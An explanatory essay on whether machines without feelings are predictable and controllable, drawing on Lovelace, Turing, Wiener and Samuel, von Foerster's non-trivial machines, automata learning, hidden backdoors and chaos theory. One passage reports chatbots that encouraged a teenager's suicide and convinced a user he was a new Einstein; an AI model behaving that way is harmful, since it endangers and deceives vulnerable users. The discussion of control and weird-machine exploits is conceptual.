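# Are non-sentient machines predictable and controllable?

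## The claim that a machine does only what it was built to do

A machine is non-sentient if it cannot have experiences such as pain or pleasure. Almost everyone considers clocks and pocket calculators non-sentient, and many people think the same of all computers. A common belief is that such a machine, because it feels and wants nothing, can do only what its makers built it to do, so they can predict and control its behaviour. This belief is older than the electronic computer. A pioneer of machine learning defended it, and people still use it in arguments over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The belief combines several claims, which need separate treatment because some of them are true.

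### Lovelace's remark

Discussions of this claim usually start with Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant this as a caution against exaggerating the engine's powers, and in the same passage she warned against undervaluing a new thing once the first excitement has passed.

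Lovelace claimed that people must supply the engine's procedure, but she did not claim that they would know its results in advance. In Note F, she observed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, as long as the series of operations was known. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients describing how the Moon's path departs from a simple orbit, and when one of them compared the rival calculations, fourteen coefficients differed in sign and only 101 agreed exactly. An engine that settled such a dispute would print numbers that no one had known.

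### State, determinism, prediction and control

A bedside lamp with a pull cord is enough to separate the ideas involved. Each pull turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. The pull is an input. The lamp's *state* is everything inside it at one moment that, together with its inputs, fixes what it does next; here that is just the position of the switch. The lamp is *deterministic*, meaning that the same state and the same inputs always give the same result. (The same pull alone does not: it sometimes brings light and sometimes darkness.)

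A machine is predictable to a given observer if that observer can say in advance, and accurately enough, what it will do. Someone looking at a lamp with a pull cord can say what the next pull will do, but someone who pulls the cord from behind a closed door and has lost count of the pulls can't, even though the lamp is the same.

The people responsible for a machine have *effective control* if they can get the behaviour they want, or stop the behaviour they do not want, in time. Suppose the switch jams while the lamp is lit. Everyone in the room can then predict that the lamp will stay on however often they pull the cord, but they cannot use the cord to control it. A lamp can also be deterministic without being predictable to everybody.

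### Turing's case for prediction, and his reply to it

The best technical support for the belief came from someone who did not hold it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described what he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another with nothing in between that matters. His example was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A small table describes the whole machine:

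| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

Anyone who has the table, the starting position and the settings of the lever can work out every later position. Turing compared this with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that a complete description of the universe at one moment would make its whole future calculable, but he thought prediction more practicable for his machines. In the physical world, very small errors can grow. Shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a discrete-state machine, small errors die out, because a switch slightly off its "on" position still counts as on and the next click starts from a clean state. Turing wrote that even for real machines, reasonably accurate knowledge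 of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later.

This advantage is a large part of why digital computers are reliable, but it covers only errors smaller than one click of Turing's wheel. It doesn't help an observer who has even one stored digit wrong. The wheel has three possible states, while the computer then working at Manchester had, by Turing's figure, about 2^165,000. To know its state, an observer would have needed the correct values of about 165,000 binary digits.

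Later in the same paper Turing took up a version of Lovelace's remark, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. His answer was blunt: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he did not calculate enough, or calculated in a hurry and took risks. Behind the objection he saw a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians especially prone, the assumption that once a fact is before a mind, all its consequences arrive with it. Having the table is one thing and having worked through it is another. (Turing had two further replies, a short program whose answers he defied anyone to predict and a learning machine whose teacher would be largely ignorant of its insides.)

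In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Delacroix argues that Turing changed the subject from originating something, which Lovelace had asked about, to causing surprise. Surprise is a poor substitute, on this view, because creatures with limited memory are surprised all the time. Delacroix's test case is the celebrated "move 37" played by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the move's value, but it was only one of the many that the rules allow. Delacroix therefore holds that AlphaGo originated nothing and instead displayed "operational" autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division.

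That seems a fair reading of Lovelace, and it breaks the link between being unoriginal and being predictable, which the common belief depends on. If Delacroix is right, a machine can be wholly unoriginal and still do what the best-informed people in the world failed to foresee. The surprise is what matters to anyone who has to predict or control a machine. AlphaGo's opponent, for example, gains nothing from learning that the winning move was not strictly creative.

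### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute reached a wide public in 1960, through the journal *Science*. Computers were by then spreading beyond the laboratory. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wanted to reject entirely what he saw as the attitude of "the man in the street" toward machines. As Wiener (1960) described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, this attitude held that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore stay subject to its makers, its operation "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy".

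Wiener's main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that IBM had developed. The simplest sort of game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. Opponents find its play rigid. A learning program stops playing from time to time, goes through the record of past games and computes which weights would have corresponded best to winning rather than losing, then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines were markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them, and were to that extent no longer under that person's "completely effective control".

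The checkers example shows that the programmer could no longer foresee the program's tactics or the weights behind them. It doesn't show that he lost control, because he could still turn the program off. Wiener had a different argument for the loss of control, based on the speed of machines and the information their operators lack. He also conceded, though his critics tend to overlook it, that perhaps people could in principle eventually understand any machine they can build. He worried that this understanding would come too late.

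Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring an infrequent malfunction. Pessimists Archive's version of the sentence also includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel wrote that the intentions a machine seems to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

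Newspapers liked this claim. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 page with a headline in which IBM experts promise that electronic brains pose no threat of taking over man's world. Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

*Will the computer outwit man?*, by the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964), gives a fuller account of Samuel's position. It describes two learning routines in his checkers program, one that stored past positions with their outcomes and another that improved how the program evaluated positions. By 1964 the program beat Samuel consistently, but he denied that this made it superior. He said it used no information or technique beyond human reach and simply had the memory, accuracy and speed to carry out in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years.

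A man who needs years to reproduce the machine's analysis cannot announce its next move before the machine makes it, so this argument undermines the claim of predictability, though it may serve as a defence of human dignity. Samuel's view of control also depended on a condition. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, but he held that people would stay in control because they would first have to understand how to instruct such machines. In Burck's report, control would grow to the extent that understanding grew. If someone could build a capable machine without that understanding, Samuel's reason for expecting people to stay in control would no longer hold.

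Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception to the claim that a machine does only what it was built to do: a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of its makers. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck was thinking here of devices such as the Perceptron, which learned by strengthening the connections between simple units after a success. Today's neural networks also learn by adjusting the strengths of connections.

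Wiener and Samuel were closer on the question of will than their exchange suggests. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were not those of "an independent will", only those of human stupidity in material form. Samuel (1981) reviewed that paper decades later in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and called Wiener's subsequent fears "largely unjustified". In another version of the same comments, he added that the 1952 conclusion "is still valid". Wiener's 1960 article does not depend on machines having a will either. The two men disagreed about whether lacking a will keeps a machine open to interference.

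### The belief today

The claim has current defenders. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) discusses a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide and another that persuaded a user he was a new Einstein. It argues that people who infer from such cases that AI threatens humanity attribute "insidious agency" to a system that is "merely doing what it was programmed to do". The Internet Governance Project argues that AI can never become truly autonomous because machines have no values and people set their objectives. *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, from University of the Arts Helsinki, summarises an article by the researcher Dominik Schlienger, who argues that computers cannot become autonomous thinkers because they run algorithms, and that talk of machine autonomy hides what people do.

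Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025) argues that people will worry less once they see that text-generating programs cannot think. It responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about AI risk. The book starts from the premise that modern AI is "grown, not crafted" and that people who grow something lose control over what it becomes.

Defenders of the claim are partly making a point about responsibility, and it is a good one. If a chatbot does harm, it makes sense to hold the people who built and sold it responsible, and calling the chatbot an agent can excuse them. But developers can be responsible for outputs they did not foresee. Nobody supposes that a developer wrote an instruction to encourage suicide. The chatbot did "what it was programmed to do" only in the sense that its output followed from its program and what the user typed, which would have been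 true of any other output.

### Four steps

These arguments form a chain, but few people state all of it. Most defend one or two links and assume the rest.

1. The machine has no sentience, so it has no will of its own.
2. It has no will, so it does only what people programmed it to do.
3. It does only what people programmed, so they can predict it.
4. They can predict it, so they can control it.

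Whether a non-sentient machine can have a will depends on what "will" means. If it means feeling a desire, the machine has no will, but this tells us little about how it will behave. If it means steering towards a goal and correcting for whatever gets in the way, no feeling is necessary. Hong explains that, in Wiener's theory, a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target are essentially the same, since both use information about the last movement to adjust the next. An argument in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, relies on this goal-seeking sense. It holds that to be dangerous, an entity must adopt a goal, break it into subgoals and know when it has achieved each one. That requires it to tell what is true, which language models supposedly cannot do. This may be true, but it is a claim about ability, to be settled by testing the models and not by whether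 they feel anything.

The argument that a machine without a will can show only programmed behaviour confuses two senses of "programmed". In the weaker sense, everything the machine does follows from its instructions, its state and its inputs, which is true of any working digital computer. In the stronger sense, a person intended or at least foresaw everything it does. Samuel moves from the weaker sense to the stronger one when he uses the phrase "subsidiary intentions". He specified the rule by which his program changed its weights, but the games it had played determined what the weights became, so he intended the outcome only in a very loose sense.

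His exception for malfunctions also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a part fails, from errors of conclusion, where a machine that is working properly prints something false. A program that generalises from past cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion.

Predicting a machine's behaviour takes more than knowing its program. In *Living Together*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) identifies three obstacles to Laplace's idea of an all-knowing intelligence, which he calls the modelling problem, the data problem and the computation problem. Applied to a machine, they mean that an observer must know the rules, know the present state and future inputs, and work out the consequences before the machine does. Writing the program provides at most the rules. An article in Creative Computing (1977) told hobbyists that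 it is wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict a program's behaviour.

The jammed lamp shows that predicting what a machine will do is not enough to control it. Control also requires an input that changes the outcome, and a person who knows which input that is and has time to use it.

### How little sentience matters

Hong offers a historical reason why feeling became so important to the argument. As computers took over work that had seemed to need intelligence, writers of the 1960s moved the essence of humanity from intellect to emotion, and feelings became the thing that machines lacked. Feelings may be a sound way to distinguish people from computers, but they are a poor guide to which of the two an observer can predict.

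Sentient beings are often easy to predict. Turing remarked that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Burck reports that Geoffrey Clarkson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how an investment trust officer chose securities and wrote a program to follow the same steps. In several tests, the program predicted the officer's portfolios very accurately, down to the names of the shares and the number of each. Lawrence adds that people in general are very predictable, given enough data on their past choices.

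Things that feel nothing can be impossible to predict, such as the roll of a die. Turing described computers with a built-in die and an instruction to throw it and store the result. He noted that an outside observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of pi, which involves no randomness.

A machine without feelings does avoid some of the trouble that feelings cause, since it doesn't sulk and can't be bribed. But people also rely heavily on shared feelings to anticipate one another. The psychologist Ulric Neisser said in Burck's article that if machines really thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing when something unexpected happens, whereas a computer, Neisser said, could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated.

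Lawrence argues more generally that "it is not sentient intelligence we should fear but non-sentient intelligence". The argument starts from the ratio of a thing's computing power to the rate at which it can communicate. By rough estimates, this ratio is about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10^16 for a human, who can express only a minute fraction of what the brain computes. People make up for this by modelling each other. A driver behind a hesitant car guesses that the driver ahead is new or looking for a parking space, having been in both situations. Computers share data nearly as fast as they process it and respond to it directly, without modelling a person, so people cannot read them the way they read each other.

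Lawrence's example is System Zero, his name for the software that selects advertisements and news. It runs tests on millions of people, finds what makes them click, and supplies more of it. His remedy is to give machines a "sentient aspect" so that they can explain their actions in terms people understand.

The ratio rests on order-of-magnitude guesses, and the paper presents its account of consciousness as speculation. The paper also shifts the meaning of "sentient". Lawrence wants machines to have enough self-awareness to justify a decision, which a program might manage without feeling anything. The example of System Zero is more convincing than the theory. System Zero has no will, doesn't malfunction, and pursues exactly the objective its owners gave it. According to Lawrence, the unplanned result was communities in which false news goes unquestioned.

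## How unseen memory makes a machine hard to predict

Someone who pulls a lamp cord from behind a closed door and loses count of the pulls no longer knows whether the lamp is on. Most machines have many more hidden facts than this. Learning a machine's behaviour by watching what it does after each input takes a few minutes for some machines, but for others that are just as deterministic and have hardly more parts, it would take longer than the human species has existed.

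### Two rules and a state

Theorists study the problem with the *finite-state machine*, which has a finite number of inputs, outputs and internal states. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, define it by two rules. When the machine is in state s and receives input a, the next-state rule, δ(s, a), gives the state it enters, and the output rule, λ(s, a), gives the output it produces. Turing's clicking wheel and the lamp are both finite-state machines.

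Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, designs one for a small job. It reads a string of zeros and ones and prints 0 whenever the number of ones so far is even, and 1 whenever it is odd. Two states are enough:

| State | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even so far | prints 0, stays even | prints 1, becomes odd |
| Odd so far | prints 1, stays odd | prints 0, becomes even |

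A thousand earlier inputs affect the next output only through this one distinction. An observer who arrives late and sees a 1 go in can't tell whether a 1 or a 0 will come out. A pilot who presses a button without knowing the autopilot's mode has the same problem.

Some differences between a machine's internal states never affect its outputs. Saranakomana calls two states equivalent if no sequence of inputs would make their outputs differ, and gives the example of a nine-state machine that behaves exactly like a five-state one. If no two states of an N-state machine are equivalent, then for any pair, some sequence of at most N − 1 inputs will make their outputs differ. An observer who knows which inputs to try can therefore quickly detect the hidden differences that matter in a small machine.

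### Von Foerster's two machines

The best-known argument that hidden state prevents prediction comes from the physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster. In a lecture in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, included in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), he contrasted two imaginary devices.

A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input. Von Foerster's example swaps letters, turning A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. Four letters allow 24 such swaps, which he calls anagrams, and an experimenter can identify the machine's anagram by testing each letter once. The result will still hold after a million years. Von Foerster thought Western culture was in love with trivial machines. He remarked that a car buyer wants a written guarantee that the car will remain a trivial machine for the next 10,000 or 100,000 kilometres.

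A *non-trivial machine* has an inner state that changes with each operation, so the same input letter may produce B now and D a moment later, depending on the machine's history. Von Foerster argues that nobody could work out such a machine from its behaviour, so the printed lecture's description of these machines as "analytically determinable" is almost certainly a misprint for "indeterminable".

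Von Foerster argues by counting the possible machines. Let n be the number of symbols, the same for input and output, and z the number of internal states. There are nz combinations of state and input, and each can have any of n outputs, so there are n^(nz) possible machines. For four symbols and 24 states, that is 4^96, or about 6.3 × 10^57. Suppose an experimenter puts a question to the machine every microsecond, and a fast computer takes another microsecond to check whether a given candidate is the right one. Von Foerster concluded that all the time since the world began would not be enough to identify the machine.

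The formula counts the possible output rules but not the possible next-state rules. Including both raises the total for this example to 96^96, roughly 10^190, which does not weaken von Foerster's conclusion. The real problem is his assumption that the experimenter must reject candidates one at a time. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find a number between one and a million, because each good question rules out half of what remains. In von Foerster's own trivial machine, a single trial in which A comes out as B likewise eliminates 18 of the 24 anagrams.

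### Ashby's box

He also had a story about a real machine that belonged to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician who had long been interested in what one can learn about a device from outside. Fischer and Cretu, in *Frictions* (2023), trace that interest to a meeting in Bristol in 1951, where Wiener described what he called the problem of the black box, a device known only by its inputs and outputs. Wiener had met a version of the problem in Princeton in 1945. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that he and a colleague had to consider two hypothetical devices captured from the Germans. The first had exploded when someone opened it. The second had labelled inputs and outputs, and the question was how to find out what it did.

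Ashby's device, built in the 1960s, is a metal box with two switches and two lamps, which gives four possible input patterns and four output patterns. Flipping either switch changes the lamps, and people who tried it found the changes very hard to predict. Von Foerster recalled that Ashby gave the box to graduate students one evening and told them to work out how it operated. They were still drawing up tables at six the next morning, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10^126 possibilities.

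Von Foerster's number does not fit his description of the box as having four inputs, four outputs and four inner states. His formula gives 4^16, about 4.3 billion. If we count the rules for both the next state and the output, each of the 16 combinations of state and input can lead to any of four next states with any of four outputs. That makes 16 choices for each combination and 16^16 machines in all, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Identifying one of them takes only 64 bits of information, the equivalent of 64 well-chosen yes-or-no answers. Each lamp pattern can carry two bits, so in principle a few dozen observations could contain enough information to identify the box. A real experiment would need more, because some observations would repeat what earlier ones had revealed, but the number of possible machines does not by itself rule out identifying the box quickly.

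The students may have lacked a method, or the box may have had more than four states. Fischer and Cretu calculated that, by von Foerster's formula, a total near 10^126 would require 52 states. A type of rotary switch once common in telephone exchanges has 52 positions, and they used one to build a replica. They wired each position to a randomly chosen table of responses and made the rotor move on whenever someone flips a switch. The original's custodians have always kept its insides secret, so nobody knows how close the guess is. Using the replica felt much like using the original, with behaviour that seemed to make sense only for short spells.

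Fischer and Cretu estimate that fully predicting the replica takes almost 422 bits of information: 416 for the wiring and the rest for the rotor's position. The wiring amounts to a table with 52 rows and four columns, and every flip of a switch reveals one entry. An experimenter who knew that the rotor advanced one step at a time and returned to its starting position after 52 steps could fill in everything that mattered with a few hundred flips, in less time than the students spent. Fischer and Cretu therefore go too far when they write that the device appears "forever enigmatic" without the 422 bits. But if the experimenter didn't know how the rotor moved, they would see only lamps going on and off with no obvious pattern.

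According to the abstract of *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* (Fischer, 2013), von Foerster's non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine whose rotors moved as the operator typed. Enigma had an enormous number of possible settings, but Allied codebreakers, including Turing, still read its messages. They knew how the machine was built and could often guess part of a message.

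### What an experiment can destroy

Knowing the construction is not always enough, though. Edward Moore, who founded the theory of experiments on such machines in 1956, imagined an experimenter who has the machine's complete table but does not know which state it is in. The experimenter may feed in any inputs and watch the outputs, and tries to deduce the state in which the machine started. For some machines that is impossible. A box with two buttons and one light is enough to show why:

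| Starting state | Press A | Press B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green, goes to 1 | red, goes to 1 |
| 2 | red, goes to 1 | green, goes to 1 |
| 3 | red, goes to 1 | red, goes to 1 |

The experimenter can distinguish any two of these states. Button A separates state 1 from either of the others, and button B separates state 2 from state 3. But the experimenter gets only one useful press. If A produces a red light, the box was in state 2 or state 3. Pressing B first would have shown which, but the box has now moved to state 1 and nothing in it records its earlier state.

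Calude, Calude and Khoussainov note in *Deterministic Automata* (1996) that this work has prompted comparisons with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. Their summary, that it is impossible to determine an automaton's initial state, needs a qualification, since the initial state of many machines can be worked out from their outputs. Lee and Yannakakis describe a three-state machine that, given the input a and then b, produces 01, 11 or 00 depending on its initial state.

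To predict a machine, an observer needs to know its present state, and the starting state matters only as a way to work that out. Anyone who has pressed one button on the box in the table knows that it is in state 1 and can predict every later light. Saranakomana proves that every machine without equivalent states has a *homing sequence*, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal the state the machine has ended up in. Moore's result is therefore a bigger problem for an accident investigator, who wants to know what state a machine was in before it failed, than for someone trying to predict what it will do next.

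A forecaster can use a homing sequence only if they are allowed to press the buttons, and nobody would run one on the controls of a working chemical plant just to learn its state. Control theorists use a related concept, observability, to describe whether a system's inputs and outputs are enough to reveal its state. A second copy of the box in the same state would also solve the problem, since the experimenter could press A on one and B on the other. That is rarely possible with physical machines but often easy with software, because an engineer can copy the program's memory and run both copies.

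### Learning a machine from its outputs

Moore's experimenter had the machine's table. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) shows that an observer who lacks the table can reconstruct it exactly, without the number of steps growing exponentially, if the observer can ask two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks what the machine does with a particular input sequence, starting from its initial state. An *equivalence query* asks whether a complete guess at the table is right. If it isn't, the observer receives a counterexample, an input sequence for which the guess gives the wrong result.

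In the pull-cord lamp example, the lamp starts dark. The learner asks whether it is lit after no pulls, after one and after two, and the answers are no, yes and no. The different results after no pulls and one pull show that the lamp has at least two states. Two pulls give the same result as none, so the learner guesses that the lamp has exactly two states and alternates between them. This is correct for an ordinary lamp. If the switch contains a hidden counter that jams it for good after a thousand pulls, the learner will receive a counterexample more than a thousand pulls long and use it to add the missing states. The number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of states and of the length of the counterexamples.

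Angluin's learner must be able to return the machine to its starting state before each new trial. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed that requirement by using homing sequences, which let the learner work out what state the machine is in instead of resetting it. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* lists their method as the general case. The method makes some of its choices at random and also finishes in a reasonable number of steps.

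These results are strong evidence against von Foerster's claim that hidden state puts a machine beyond analysis, but they hold only under certain conditions. The machine must have a manageable number of states and must not change its rules during the experiment. The learner must be free to choose the inputs. Someone must also supply the counterexamples, which is the most demanding condition, because a person who could always say whether a guess was right would already understand the machine. Observation alone cannot replace that person, because any finite set of observations of the lamp is compatible with a hidden counter that changes the lamp's behavior one pull later.

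Yannakakis describes a practical substitute that he developed with Doron Peled and Moshe Vardi. A learning program builds a model of the black box, and a second program searches the model for violations of a required property, such as a telephone that gives no dial tone when someone lifts the receiver. If it finds one, the testers try the same inputs on the real system. Either the fault is real or the model is wrong, and if the model is wrong, the learner gets a counterexample without a separate search. If the model contains no violation, someone still has to check that it matches the machine, which can take a great deal of work.

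### The combination lock

How much work this takes depends on the type of machine. One type that Moore also studied is like an electronic lock with ten digit keys and a secret sequence of 20 digits. The lock has 21 states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to all 20. A right digit moves it one state forward and a wrong one sends it back. Its only output is a light that stays off until the whole sequence is complete.

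A person who doesn't know the sequence can only try combinations. According to Yannakakis, a lock with d inputs and n states has d^(n−1) of them, or 10^20 here. Trying them all at one per microsecond would take over three million years.

Now compare this with Ashby's box as von Foerster described it. The box had about 1.8 × 10^19 possible designs and the lock has 10^20 possible combinations, so by von Foerster's method of counting they are almost equally hard. The difference lies in how much each observation reveals. A pattern of lamps on the box can carry two bits. A failed attempt on the lock rules out one combination in a hundred billion billion and says nothing about the rest. (The box could itself be a lock, but with four inputs and four states it would have only 4^3, or 64, combinations.)

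A small change to the output, a click after every correct digit, would make the lock easy to open. The person at the keypad would then need at most ten tries for each of the 20 digits, or 200 in all. The lock would still have 21 states and 10^20 possible combinations, but the clicks would reveal which state it is in.

Angluin's method would also open the silent lock quickly, because someone else has already searched for the combination. After a few attempts, the learner would guess that the light never comes on. It would then be given a counterexample, and every possible counterexample contains the combination.

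Locks like this are unusual. The outputs of a randomly assembled machine generally reveal its state eventually, and von Foerster himself pointed out that an opaque machine becomes predictable once it settles into a repeating cycle, even if nobody knows what produces the cycle. But people have good reasons to build machines whose outputs hide their state, and a fault that appears only after a rare series of events looks like a lock to the person testing for it.

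### Turing's thousand units

Turing knew from his work with ciphers how little one might learn about a machine from its outputs. In the 1950 paper, he did not think that observing a discrete-state machine for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", would always reveal enough to predict its future behaviour. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried.

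This program is hard to predict for a different reason from the lock. Each unit of storage held one binary digit, so there were at most 2^1000 possible programs, about 10^301. A sixteen-figure reply can carry about 53 bits, so about twenty replies might in principle give an observer enough information to identify the right program. But finding the one program that fits those replies could require searching through an impossibly large number of candidates. Modern ciphers rely on this difficulty. Their designers publish the method, keep only the key secret, and expect an eavesdropper who has collected many examples to be no better at predicting the next one.

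Turing's program also shows that hidden state isn't the only thing that makes a machine hard to predict from outside. If the program always gave the same reply to the same number, it was a trivial machine in von Foerster's sense, because earlier inputs didn't affect its replies. Von Foerster held that such machines are predictable, but he had a table with four rows in mind. The table for Turing's program would have 10^16 rows, and at two seconds per row an observer would need more than 600 million years to fill it in. Anyone who had the program could run it and get the next reply in two seconds.

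### States that nobody intended

Software makers are usually better placed than Turing's challenger because they have a design to check the finished program against. Lee and Yannakakis call this check *conformance testing*. They point out that for any test, however long, someone could build a faulty machine that passes it by putting the fault somewhere the test does not reach. Testers therefore have to assume a limit on the number of states in the finished machine, usually the number in the design.

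Under that assumption, a finite test can establish whether the machine matches its design. If the machine reliably reports its state on request, the tester only has to try every transition and check the resulting state. A design with 100 states and ten inputs has 1,000 transitions. If the machine can't report its state but has a reliable reset, the length of the test can grow with the number of inputs times the cube of the number of states. For the same design, that means roughly ten million inputs, which a computer can easily handle. According to Yannakakis, almost all designs need far shorter tests.

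Yannakakis shows that if the finished machine may have k more states than the design, the test becomes longer by a factor of d^k, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, six extra states make the test a million times longer. In the worst case, the extra states work like a combination lock. The machine follows the design until it receives the right sequence of inputs, then enters a part that was never in the design.

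Real programs nearly always have extra states. Yannakakis gives a telephone as one example of a finite-state machine, with states such as "idle" and "dial tone" and inputs such as lifting the receiver or pressing a digit. Suppose its program has eight intended states, numbered 0 to 7, and stores the number of the current one in a single byte of memory. A byte can hold 256 different values, so 248 of them match no intended state. The program also has to remember the digits dialled so far, and every additional variable multiplies the number of possible combinations. Most of these will never occur if the program is correct. How hard the program is to predict depends on how many of them some sequence of inputs can reach.

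Suppose also that the programmer reserved space for 15 dialled digits, that the next byte in memory holds the state, and that the program never checks how many digits the caller has entered. A sixteenth digit then overwrites the state. If that digit is a 5, the telephone enters state 5 without any of the steps that should lead there, perhaps including the one that starts charging for the call. If it is a 9, there is no such state, so the program reads past the end of its seven-entry list and treats whatever is stored there as an instruction about what to do next.

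The same sixteen digits will have the same effect tomorrow if the rest of the telephone's memory is the same, because nothing random has happened and no part has failed.

Once a program is in a state its designers did not intend, its ordinary instructions keep running, but on data that no longer mean what the designers assumed. Each further input moves the program to another unintended state. Attackers who understand these moves choose inputs that combine them into something useful to them, such as copying a file or switching off a password check. In effect, they are programming a second computer that the designers built by accident, which security researchers call a *weird machine*. Under Thomas Dullien's formal definition of the term, an attack is a program for such a machine.

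This is why a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of security. Ordinary callers do not dial sixteen digits, and neither will statistical tests that imitate them, but an attacker will try it on the first day.

Programmers can also add extra states deliberately. Someone who wants a secret way into a system can write a few lines of code that do nothing until a particular 20-digit number arrives. Testers who work only from outside would, like the person at the silent lock, have three million years of combinations to try. But a colleague who reads the source code may notice the lines in an afternoon.

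## Why simple, fully known rules can still be unpredictable

Someone who has read a machine's complete program or blueprint may still be unable to predict what it will do. They also have to measure the machine's present state and work out what follows from it, and either task can be impossible in practice, even for a simple machine. Some machines with a one-line rule have behavior that no one can forecast, while others with more parts than anyone could count behave exactly as expected.

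### How a small error grows

The standard example is the *logistic map*, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, then 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216, and so on. Anyone with a pocket calculator can do this arithmetic. Suppose the true starting value was 0.201, but the observer measured it as 0.200.

| Step | Forecast from 0.200 | True course from 0.201 |
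|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

The forecast is good for about six steps and worthless by the tenth.

Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the rule's graph at that point, which is 4 − 8x. Near x = 0.5 the slope is almost zero and the error nearly vanishes, while near 0 or 1 the error almost quadruples. Over a long run the growth and the shrinkage combine to a doubling per step on average. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, expresses this as a single number, the average of the logarithms of these factors:

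λ = the long-run average of ln |4 − 8x| over the values of x that the map visits

A small error δ becomes about δe^(λn) after n steps. If λ is negative, errors die out. If λ is positive and the system stays within bounds, the system is usually *chaotic*. The logistic map stays within bounds, and its λ is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Ordinary computer arithmetic is accurate to about 10^−15. An error of that size, doubling at each step, makes the forecast useless after about 50 steps, because 2^50 is roughly 10^15. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rate as about 3.3 steps for each decimal digit of precision. An instrument ten times as accurate therefore adds only about three steps, and a forecast of 1,000 steps would need a starting value correct to about 300 digits, far more than any instrument can provide.

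The logistic map even has an exact solution, found by the mathematicians Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann:

x_n = sin²(2^n arcsin √x₀)

This formula gives the value at step n without computing the steps in between. It doesn't help the forecaster, because it multiplies any error in the starting angle by 2^n. Angelidis and colleagues prove that its forecasts fail at practically the same step as those made one step at a time.

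Angelidis and colleagues also describe a computation that stays exact. It converts the logistic map into an equivalent rule, the tent map, which doubles a number below one half and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Starting from 3/11, the tent map gives 6/11, 10/11, 2/11, 4/11, 8/11 and then 6/11 again. The denominator stays at 11, so a computer that stores fractions can follow the sequence forever without rounding. They suggest that this method could make price forecasts reliable in chaotic economic models, but it doesn't remove measurement errors, so it would work only for someone who knew the starting values exactly.

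### Pendulums and microchips

A double pendulum is a physical device with the same sensitivity. One rod hangs from a pivot and a second hangs from the end of the first. Its equations have been in textbooks for generations. Stony Brook University describes a demonstration with two double pendulums side by side. However closely the demonstrator matches the way they start, they eventually move in almost completely different ways.

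The same pendulum can also be easy to predict. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, found that regular motion predominates at low and high energies, while chaotic motion becomes abundant in between. The pendulum's parts are the same at every energy, so nobody could tell from a list of them whether its motion will be regular or chaotic.

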